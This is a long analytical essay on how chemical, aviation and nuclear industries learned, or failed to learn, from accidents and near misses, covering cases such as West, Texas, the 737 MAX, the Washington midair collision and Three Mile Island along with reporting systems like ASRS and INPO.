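The rules did not cover the chemical that exploded in West, a small town in Texas. On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and wrecked a nursing home, a block of flats and a school, which the town had allowed close to the depot. Ammonium nitrate was on neither OSHA's nor EPA's list of hazardous chemicals, although it had killed more than 500 people in Texas City's harbour in 1947. President Barack Obama ordered a review of chemical safety afterwards. As a result, EPA strengthened its rule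 in 2017, but it did not add ammonium nitrate to its list.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also tried to improve safety without waiting for new laws. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accident prevention and dealing with the public.

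Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions figures that American factories had to publish under the 1986 Act. They found that members improved no faster than other companies, and probably more slowly. The trade association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much.

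In a 2013 paper, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran looked at accidents rather than emissions, and estimated that Responsible Care had made accidents about two thirds less likely at members' plants between 1988 and 2001. The estimate depends on a statistical correction for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. A company might have put more effort into preventing explosions, which destroy its own property, than into reducing pollution, which mostly harms other people.

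### Kletz on forgetting

Kletz argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that organisations have no memory. People learn from accidents, but they retire or change jobs, and the report stays in a file that their successors never open. Some years later a manager removes a piece of equipment or drops a procedure because nobody remembers what it was for, and the accident happens again.

Kletz proposed simple remedies. He wanted every code and instruction to include a note on the accident that had led to it, and staff to discuss old accidents regularly, including those at other companies. For example, if a plant's instructions require operators to keep the stirrer running until a reactor has cooled, a new manager might shorten this step to save time. A note explaining what happened at Seveso would make that harder to justify.

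The accidents at Texas City and West partly support Kletz. Flixborough had already shown the danger of putting crowded buildings beside a hazardous process, and the danger of ammonium nitrate had been clear for much longer.

But some companies have accidents even when the warning is recent and specific. In May 2026 a chemical tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that an inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed. If the company had that warning and left the tank in use, better records would not have helped much. Investigators had not finished by late November, when crews were still taking the tank apart and preserving evidence, according to Occupational Health & Safety's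 *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026).

### The dispute over American accident data

Companies covered by EPA's rule reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of registered sites also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the rate went from about 1.19 to 0.70 accidents per 100 sites. This gives a halving time of about twelve years:

$$T = \frac{9}{\log_2(1.19/0.70)} \approx 12$$

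By contrast, accident reports to the Chemical Safety Board rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, according to an analysis by the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. Companies must report serious accidental releases to the Board. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* adds that 103 of the more than 650 accidents reported since April 2020 were fatal.

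The two sets of figures are hard to compare. Painting & Coating Industry points out that the Board's data include sites EPA's rule does not cover and do not show which sites are covered. The Board's reporting requirement dates only from 2020, so part of the increase may come from companies learning they must report. EPA's count stops in 2023 and leaves out chemicals not on its list. The decline at sites covered by EPA's rule is probably real, but it does not show that accidents are falling across American industry.

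Even if accidents did decline, the rules may not have caused it. Accidents are concentrated at a few plants. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 530 accidents at chemical manufacturing plants between 2004 and 2013. The 99 plants with more than one accident had 371 of them, or 70 percent. A regulator might therefore prevent many accidents by concentrating on plants with a bad record, but this would do little to prevent a catastrophe at a plant with no earlier accidents.

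### EPA's changing rule

Successive administrations have drawn different conclusions from the disputed data and changed the law accordingly. EPA's 2017 rule required refineries, paper mills and chemical plants to examine whether they could use safer chemicals or designs. The agency dropped this requirement in 2019. EPA (2024) restored a version of it, partly because serious accidents were still happening, and required some of the riskiest plants to adopt at least one practicable safety measure. In February 2026, EPA proposed removing most of these requirements.

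Such an examination might change refineries' use of hydrogen fluoride, a very poisonous acid. In tests in the 1980s, researchers released 1,000 gallons of it and expected most to pool on the ground, but it formed a low cloud that could travel for miles. In June 2019 a corroded pipe burst at a refinery in Philadelphia, and more than 5,000 pounds of the acid escaped. The wind happened to carry it away from nearby homes. Close to 50 American refineries still use hydrogen fluoride, although others make petrol without it.

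Under the 2026 proposal, only new processes would need the analysis of safer alternatives. A company would have to hire an outside auditor after two accidents in five years, instead of after one as the 2024 rule requires. EPA estimates that companies would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. It argues that accidents were already falling before the 2024 rule and that nobody has shown that the extra requirements prevent accidents.

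The Environmental Protection Network, which opposes the proposal, replies in *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) that data from before 2024 cannot show whether the 2024 rule works. It adds that 335 of the accidents between 2014 and 2023 affected people or property outside the plant. EPA (2020) had already had to answer a complaint that it had undercounted accidents and so exaggerated the decline.

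Evidence from the states also leaves unclear whether requiring companies to consider safer technology reduces accidents. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates were no lower in places that already had such a requirement. It later concluded that New Jersey, which has one, had too few accidents in the relevant industries (between none and two a year) to show whether it worked. Rules against rare disasters generally have this problem, and it may take decades to measure their effect.

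Most of the 2024 requirements are not due to take effect until May 2027, so EPA may withdraw them before companies have to comply. The public comment period has closed, and the law firm Spencer Fane expects a final rule later in 2026 (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, August 2026).

A separate EPA rule has taken even longer. In 1990 Congress told the government to require plans for large spills of hazardous substances into water. EPA issued the rule in 2024 and gave companies until June 2027 to submit their plans. In October 2026 it extended the deadline to June 2030 (Carter 2026, *EPA Spill Rule*).

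### The future of the Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board may lose its funding. President Donald Trump tried to close it during his first term and proposed no money for it in fiscal 2026. The administration argues that the Board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA, according to Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025). But those agencies write and enforce the rules, so without the Board they would sometimes investigate their own failures. The United States avoids a similar conflict in aviation by keeping accident investigators separate from the regulator.

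Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) open in January 2026 with about $14 million for the rest of the fiscal year, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* shows that the president has again proposed no funding, this time for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The Board was still publishing investigations in September 2026, including one into a June 2025 explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports that someone had opened valves by mistake, which let flammable gas flow back into a furnace. The explosion caused $95 million in damage, and the Board took fifteen months to publish its findings.

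## Aviation since 1974: learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727, Flight 514, was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, west of Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was more than 40 miles away. According to FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the captain told the first officer, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom." That 1,800-foot minimum applied only to a later part of the approach, and until then the aircraft should have stayed above 3,400 feet. It hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

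Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through a programme United had recently started for reporting dangers anonymously. The airline warned its other pilots and told the FAA. But according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), there was no generally accepted way to quickly warn everyone else who flew into Dulles.

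The crash led to several changes, which Werfelman (2024) describes in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation. Controllers changed how they worded clearances, because pilots had been taking "cleared for the approach" to mean they could safely descend. Airlines installed devices that warn pilots when the ground is getting too close, and the government set up a national system for reporting near misses.

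### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975. Because the FAA could suspend pilots' licences, pilots who had broken a rule had good reason not to report it to the agency. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, sixteen and a half months after the TWA crash.

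Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, descends 500 feet too low, notices and climbs again. She has ten days to send NASA a report. Analysts there study it and remove anything that could identify her. According to the pilot-training site Boldmethod, they return the strip of the form with her name on it as proof that she reported, and destroy the original. NASA can then alert whoever can correct the chart, and other airlines can find the case in a database.

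If the FAA discovers the low descent from its own radar records, it can still find that she broke a rule, and the finding goes on her record, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. But the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was her first violation in five years. It also promises not to use her report against her. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached, so nobody can use the system to escape responsibility for a crash.

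By 1996 ASRS had handled more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts without revealing any reporter's identity. The FAA pays for most of the system, but NASA funds the director's position to help keep the system independent, according to NASA (2017).

The reports cannot show how common a danger is. If the number of reports about one airport doubles, flying there may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more willing to report problems.

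### An independent investigator

The NTSB began work in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. A near miss in June 1972 showed why investigators might need more distance from the regulator, and how little they could do without its help. A cargo door burst open on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door's lock and to the floor. The FAA let the manufacturer arrange changes to the door informally instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 burst open near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

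Congress removed the NTSB entirely from the Department of Transportation under a law that took effect in April 1975, so that the department would not judge its own work, as the Commerce Department had in the 1930s. Later that year, NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) blamed the TWA crash mostly on the crew, but also criticised the FAA for having known for several years that pilots and controllers understood clearances differently.

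The NTSB could still only make recommendations, so even an independent one could not have forced the FAA to act on the DC-10's door.

### Crew resource management

In some accidents, a crew member noticed the danger but failed to persuade the captain. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were preparing to leave Tenerife in fog. The captain of the KLM aircraft began take-off without clearance while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was out of the way. The captain, one of KLM's most senior instructors, said emphatically that it was and kept going. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

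On 28 December 1978 a United DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

After the Portland crash, the NTSB recommended training captains to use their crews' advice and other crew members to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a course in 1981. This training became known as crew resource management. A first officer learns, for example, to say "We have ten minutes of fuel and need to land now" instead of remarking that the fuel is getting low.

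In July 1989 an engine on a United DC-10 broke apart and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by varying the power of the other two engines. They crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain, Alfred Haynes, gave much of the credit to the training.

Crews who take these courses usually communicate better in simulators, but accidents are too rare for researchers to easily measure the effect on safety. The FAA did not require the training for all airline pilots until March 1998, more than nineteen years after the Portland crash.

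### Data from ordinary flights

Crews can report only the problems they notice. Flight recorders can reveal others, but for decades most airlines looked at the recordings only after something had gone wrong. British airlines began analysing data from ordinary flights in the 1960s, and American airlines followed in the 1990s. Suppose 3 percent of an airline's landings at one airport are too fast, compared with 0.5 percent elsewhere. Each crew may think its landing was normal, but an analyst can see the pattern and look for the cause.

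Pilots and airlines had to trust that the FAA would not use the data to punish them. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said in November 2026 that legal protection for this information had been essential, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). He traced the cooperation to a series of accidents in the 1990s.

Those accidents also led the government, airlines, manufacturers and unions to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. According to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, its members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data. They studied past accidents and current data, chose the changes likely to save the most lives, and checked whether the changes worked. Higgins proposes a similar group for AI.

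The target was to cut the fatality rate on American airlines by 80 percent by 2007, compared with 1994–96. Barnett (2015) measured the result in two ways:

| | 1994–96 | 2007–15 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death per flight | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 56.1 million | 95% |
| Risk of death per boarding | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 127.2 million | 98% |

The two measures differ because a crash that kills everyone on a small aircraft counts as much per flight as one that kills everyone on a jumbo jet, but much less per boarding. Nearly all the deaths in the later period came from the 2009 crash of a 74-seat aircraft near Buffalo.

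American airlines easily beat the target, but not only because of the team's work. The mid-1990s were an unusually bad period, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft with safer ones.

### The worldwide record

Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated the worldwide risk by dividing the number of passengers killed by the number of boardings. They included deliberate attacks, and counted deaths from COVID-19 caught on aircraft separately. MIT News gives their results:

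| Years | Risk of death per boarding | Times safer than the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 |

Barnett (2018) reports in *Airline Safety* that seven of about four billion passengers died in 2017, but no one would expect every year to be that safe.

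The study measured the decline but did not test what caused it. Barnett suggests likely causes, including collision-avoidance equipment, better training and the work of the FAA and NTSB.

The gains have been uneven. In 2018–2022, the risk in the least safe group of countries was about one in 2.2 million, 36.5 times the risk in the safest group. That is slightly worse than the world average for 1998–2007, even though airlines everywhere could by then have used what others had learned.

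### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated the final approval of MCAS to Boeing, and the FAA's own certification engineers did not examine the software in detail until after the first crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

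That crash came on 29 October 2018, when Lion Air Flight 610 dived into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had a near miss the evening before. MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down, but a different crew switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. Their captain reported some of the faults but not that the crew had switched off the motor.

The FAA had a good idea of the cause within days. On 7 November it ordered airlines to tell pilots to respond to the fault with an existing procedure. On 3 December it finished a risk analysis, which found that the fault could cause 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the analysis assumed 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked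 on new software, due in April 2019.

A rough calculation shows why waiting might have seemed reasonable. About 350 of the aircraft were flying that winter, and the new software was a little over four months (0.36 years) away. If each of the 4,800 aircraft would fly for 25 years, the expected number of crashes before April was

$$15.4 \times \frac{350 \times 0.36}{4{,}800 \times 25} \approx 0.016$$

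or a chance of about 1.6 percent. But the FAA had assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the chance would be about 16 percent. Nobody had good evidence for the assumption, and the crew of Flight 610 had just failed to save their aircraft.

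On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots had switched off the motor that moved the tail, as the FAA's instructions said, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the agency's decision in December 2018 not to ground the aircraft, saying the agency had believed its November order was sufficient.

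The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software to compare two sensors. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and the FAA's weak oversight. It also noted that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules; if it had, the rules were inadequate.

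### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following a Potomac River route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, according to NTSB (2025). Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other traffic. The Army crew said twice that they had the jet in sight, but they were probably looking at something else. The controller told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction, and the two aircraft collided at 278 feet.

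The FAA's own data showed the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about once for every 62 commercial flights in or out. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically (Michigan Public, 2025).

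*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains how so many warnings led to little action. An FAA computer system had flagged 874 possible problems in the area from June 2022 to May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near collision. The Army did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme. Helicopter operators often never learned that they had set off an airliner's collision alarm, though one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

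Controllers at the airport had noticed the problem years earlier. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route, but FAA managers did not adopt the idea. The group also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and the FAA refused because it used that term only for dangers on the ground.

In 1974 a warning failed to reach the pilots who needed it, whereas in Washington the people who could have moved the route had plenty of warnings and did not act on them. Years of safe landings may have made the encounters seem normal, much as the shuttle's safe returns made foam strikes seem acceptable. The NTSB also found that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

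In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the data and act on warnings as part of the probable cause. The report also attributes the collision to the reliance on pilots' eyesight, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of errors in their altimeters.

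Some changes came quickly. The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the collision, and removed the dangerous part of the route from its charts three days after the NTSB made an urgent recommendation in March 2025.

Equipment changes have taken much longer. Aircraft in busy airspace must normally broadcast their positions, but most do not have to carry the receivers that show pilots where other aircraft are. The helicopter was not broadcasting, but the NTSB concluded that this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no receiver. In a simulation, a system with a receiver warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

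The NTSB had been pressing for such warnings since at least 2008, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA wrote that it would not pursue additional requirements. In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its new recommendations unacceptable, including the one on receivers, because the FAA had not said whether it would write a rule.

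Congress may now decide the matter. Leading lawmakers agreed on receivers for civilian aircraft in November. On 7 December 2026 they announced a compromise that also covers military aircraft, except on special high-security missions. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that they expected to include the compromise in a large year-end legislative package.

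## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

From 1976 American pilots had a national system for reporting near misses, but nuclear reactor operators had nothing as good. Their companies sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thousands of reports of faults and mistakes, but nobody systematically studied them for dangers that might recur at other plants. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and its operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

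### The accident

In the reactor at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators. There it boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser was connected to the reactor's own water. A cushion of steam at the top of the tank kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

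At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened. Within seconds the control rods dropped in and stopped the chain reaction. Backup feedwater pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because valves on both supply lines were closed, as NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reported eight days later. Operators found and opened those valves after about eight minutes.

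The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and the reactor's water began to escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

After two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began adding water. The operators soon cut the flow back because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. Without the pressuriser's steam cushion, a small change in temperature could cause a damaging jump in pressure. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core and judged it from the level in the pressuriser, which normally worked. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water near the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up towards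 the leak, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

For more than an hour and a half, large pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core, which cooled it well enough. Then the pumps began to vibrate and the operators switched them off. The steam separated from the water, and the water soon fell below the top of the core. The fuel was still producing about 1 percent of its full-power heat, enough to boil away roughly a tonne of water a minute. At 6:22 a.m., after a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected a leak, the operators closed a second valve in the same pipe. By then the fuel was badly damaged, and they did not restore steady cooling until the evening.

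The steel vessel and the containment building held. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people living nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. If harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, as regulators usually assume, that dose would cause about one fatal cancer among them. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing found more lung cancer downwind of the plant and argued that the official doses were too low. But about 2,000 people who sued the plant's former owners could not show that they had received a harmful dose, and an appeals court dismissed their cases in 2003, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

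### The warning from Davis-Besse

The Ohio reactor was Davis-Besse, near Toledo. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both it and the reactor at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse also lost feedwater. Its relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. The pressuriser filled, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

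| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power beforehand | 9% | 97% |
| Time before operators stopped the leak | 20 to 25 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Damage to the core | None | About half melted |

Davis-Besse was a new plant running at low power, so its fuel produced little heat after the shutdown. Its operators also found the leak much sooner. Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, later defended the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

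Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. In November 1977 he wrote a memo suggesting that the company tell its customers when not to cut back emergency cooling. A colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed a new instruction for operators.

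The proposal then stalled. The department that dealt with customers worried that following it might fill the pressuriser completely, which operators had learned to avoid. In August 1978 that department asked another group of engineers to settle the question. The group's manager thought it was a routine matter, and the department waited months for an answer. Babcock & Wilcox sent out the instruction only after the accident.

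Others had also noticed the danger. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, had worked out that a small leak could make the pressuriser level misleading. He sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in the spring of 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had spent months trying to interest his superiors in Davis-Besse. He eventually bypassed them and met two of the agency's five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

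Several experts understood the fault, and the remedy was a page of instructions that would have cost almost nothing. The instructions did not reach the control room because nobody at Babcock & Wilcox or the NRC had the job of deciding what one plant's mishap meant for the others. After the accident, the NRC took only eight days to send reactor owners a list of six human, design and mechanical failures.

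### The Kemeny Commission and the action plan

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, released at the end of October 1979, concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. The commission counted much more than the operators' errors as human failures. It criticised their training, their confusing procedures and a control room in which more than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. It also blamed Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the plant's owner, because people at all three had come to believe that reactors were already safe enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who later based a theory of unavoidable accidents on this one, thought that even good operators could not have understood the plant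 in time.

The commission thought the NRC's five commissioners could not manage the agency and wanted a single administrator to replace them. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more power. The commission also urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and to study its operating experience systematically.

In May 1980, fourteen months after the accident, the NRC published an action plan that included some requirements directly addressing what had gone wrong. Control rooms had to show the actual position of relief valves and how close the reactor's water was to boiling. Each shift needed an adviser with engineering training. Companies also had to rewrite their emergency procedures, which had required operators to identify the type of accident before they could find the instructions for it. At Three Mile Island, operators misidentified the accident, so the instructions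 for a leak were no help. The new procedures let operators respond to symptoms, for example by adding water whenever the reactor's water was close to boiling, whatever the cause.

Other requirements went well beyond this accident. Companies had to make emergency plans with state and local officials for the area within about ten miles of each plant. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and opened an operations centre staffed day and night.

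The regulators wrote most of these rules before anyone knew how severe the accident had been. Radiation kept people out of the reactor building until July 1980. Engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982 and found a large empty space where the top of the core had been. Later in the decade, they established that about 20 tonnes of molten fuel had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel.

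### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979 the electricity companies that owned reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Their executives commonly believed that an accident at one company's reactor could close everyone else's. Within weeks of Three Mile Island, the NRC had other owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut them down for changes. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, after the executives' view.

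Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant would cost its owner $2 billion and each of 50 other companies $100 million in closures and new rules. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by one in a thousand is worth $2 million to the owner but $7 million to the whole industry. An owner considering only its own losses would refuse to spend $4 million on it. The other companies therefore had a reason to want some power over how each owner ran its plant.

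INPO gives them that power mainly through inspections. About every two years, a team of some 20 people spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators and mechanics at work and compare them with the best practice they know. The team reports privately to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but at an annual meeting it has shown chief executives how their plants compared with everyone else's, and few wanted to be at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurance company also requires INPO membership and charges more for plants with poor ratings.

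INPO also began passing lessons from each plant to the others, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse. Its staff read reports of mishaps from every plant, pick out the ones that could matter elsewhere and send recommendations to all members. Inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on them. If this system had existed in 1977, a team visiting Three Mile Island could have asked operators what they would do if the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell.

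Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant shows both INPO's influence and its limits. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders that their whole approach to running reactors had to change, and in early 1988 the chief executive and the president both left. Rees thought that INPO's private pressure worked partly because companies knew the NRC could step in.

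INPO keeps its findings about individual plants confidential. Managers therefore speak more freely to its inspectors, much as pilots do when they report to NASA, but people living near a badly run plant cannot find out what INPO has found there. A campaign group sued for copies of INPO reports that the NRC held, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them confidential.

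Other industries' attempts to regulate themselves have been less successful. In August 2010, INPO's chief executive and a former chairman described its methods to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate body, but the oil industry took its safety standards largely from the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places.

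But the nuclear companies still control INPO. According to INPO's account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member companies. As of January 2026, it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, reactor owners in other countries joined the Americans in a similar international association.

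### How performance changed

Deaths cannot measure the improvement, because no accident at an American commercial reactor has killed a member of the public through radiation. Analysts use three other measures. An unplanned automatic shutdown means that something has gone wrong and puts extra demands on safety equipment. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The NRC also counts significant events, such as the unexpected failure of a safety system. These fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997, which gives a halving time of

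$$T = \frac{12}{\log_2(2.38/0.10)} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide which events at nuclear plants are significant, so part of the fall in significant events may reflect changes in their judgement. For comparison, deaths per mile on American roads have taken about 25 years to halve.

The remaining measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year.

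| Year | Average capacity factor of US reactors |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 65% |
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1985 | 58% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 1995 | 77% |
| 2000 | 88% |
| 2010 | 91% |

A high capacity factor mostly reflects good maintenance and management, but a company can also raise it for a while by putting off repairs. Capacity factors were low in the early 1980s partly because plants had to close for long periods to install new equipment that the NRC required.

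Deregulation cannot explain most of the improvement, although some economists give it much of the credit. The average capacity factor had already risen from 56 to 77 percent by 1995, before deregulation led to any reactor sales. From the late 1990s, many states let electricity companies compete, and about half of the country's reactors passed to owners who earned money only when the reactors ran. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that competition and mergers had raised output by about 10 percent, mostly through fewer and shorter closures. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not worsened at these reactors and may have improved.

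The improvement may also have come from reactors outgrowing their early faults. Suppose a new reactor has eight unplanned shutdowns a year and an older one has two. If a third of all reactors are new, the average is four. Once companies stop opening new ones, the average eventually falls to two without anyone improving anything. Dozens of American reactors opened in the 1980s and very few afterwards, so this effect was real. Owners also closed several troubled reactors in the 1990s, which improved the average record of those that remained. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a fall of more than 95 percent in significant events.

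INPO's contribution is harder to separate from the NRC's. Both started work on the same problems at the same time and covered every American reactor, so there are no reactors without INPO to compare with.

It is also unclear whether good scores mean a low risk of disaster. In 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the highest of the NRC's five performance categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The Davis-Besse plant also had good scores in early 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the thick steel lid of its reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the high-pressure water. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February.

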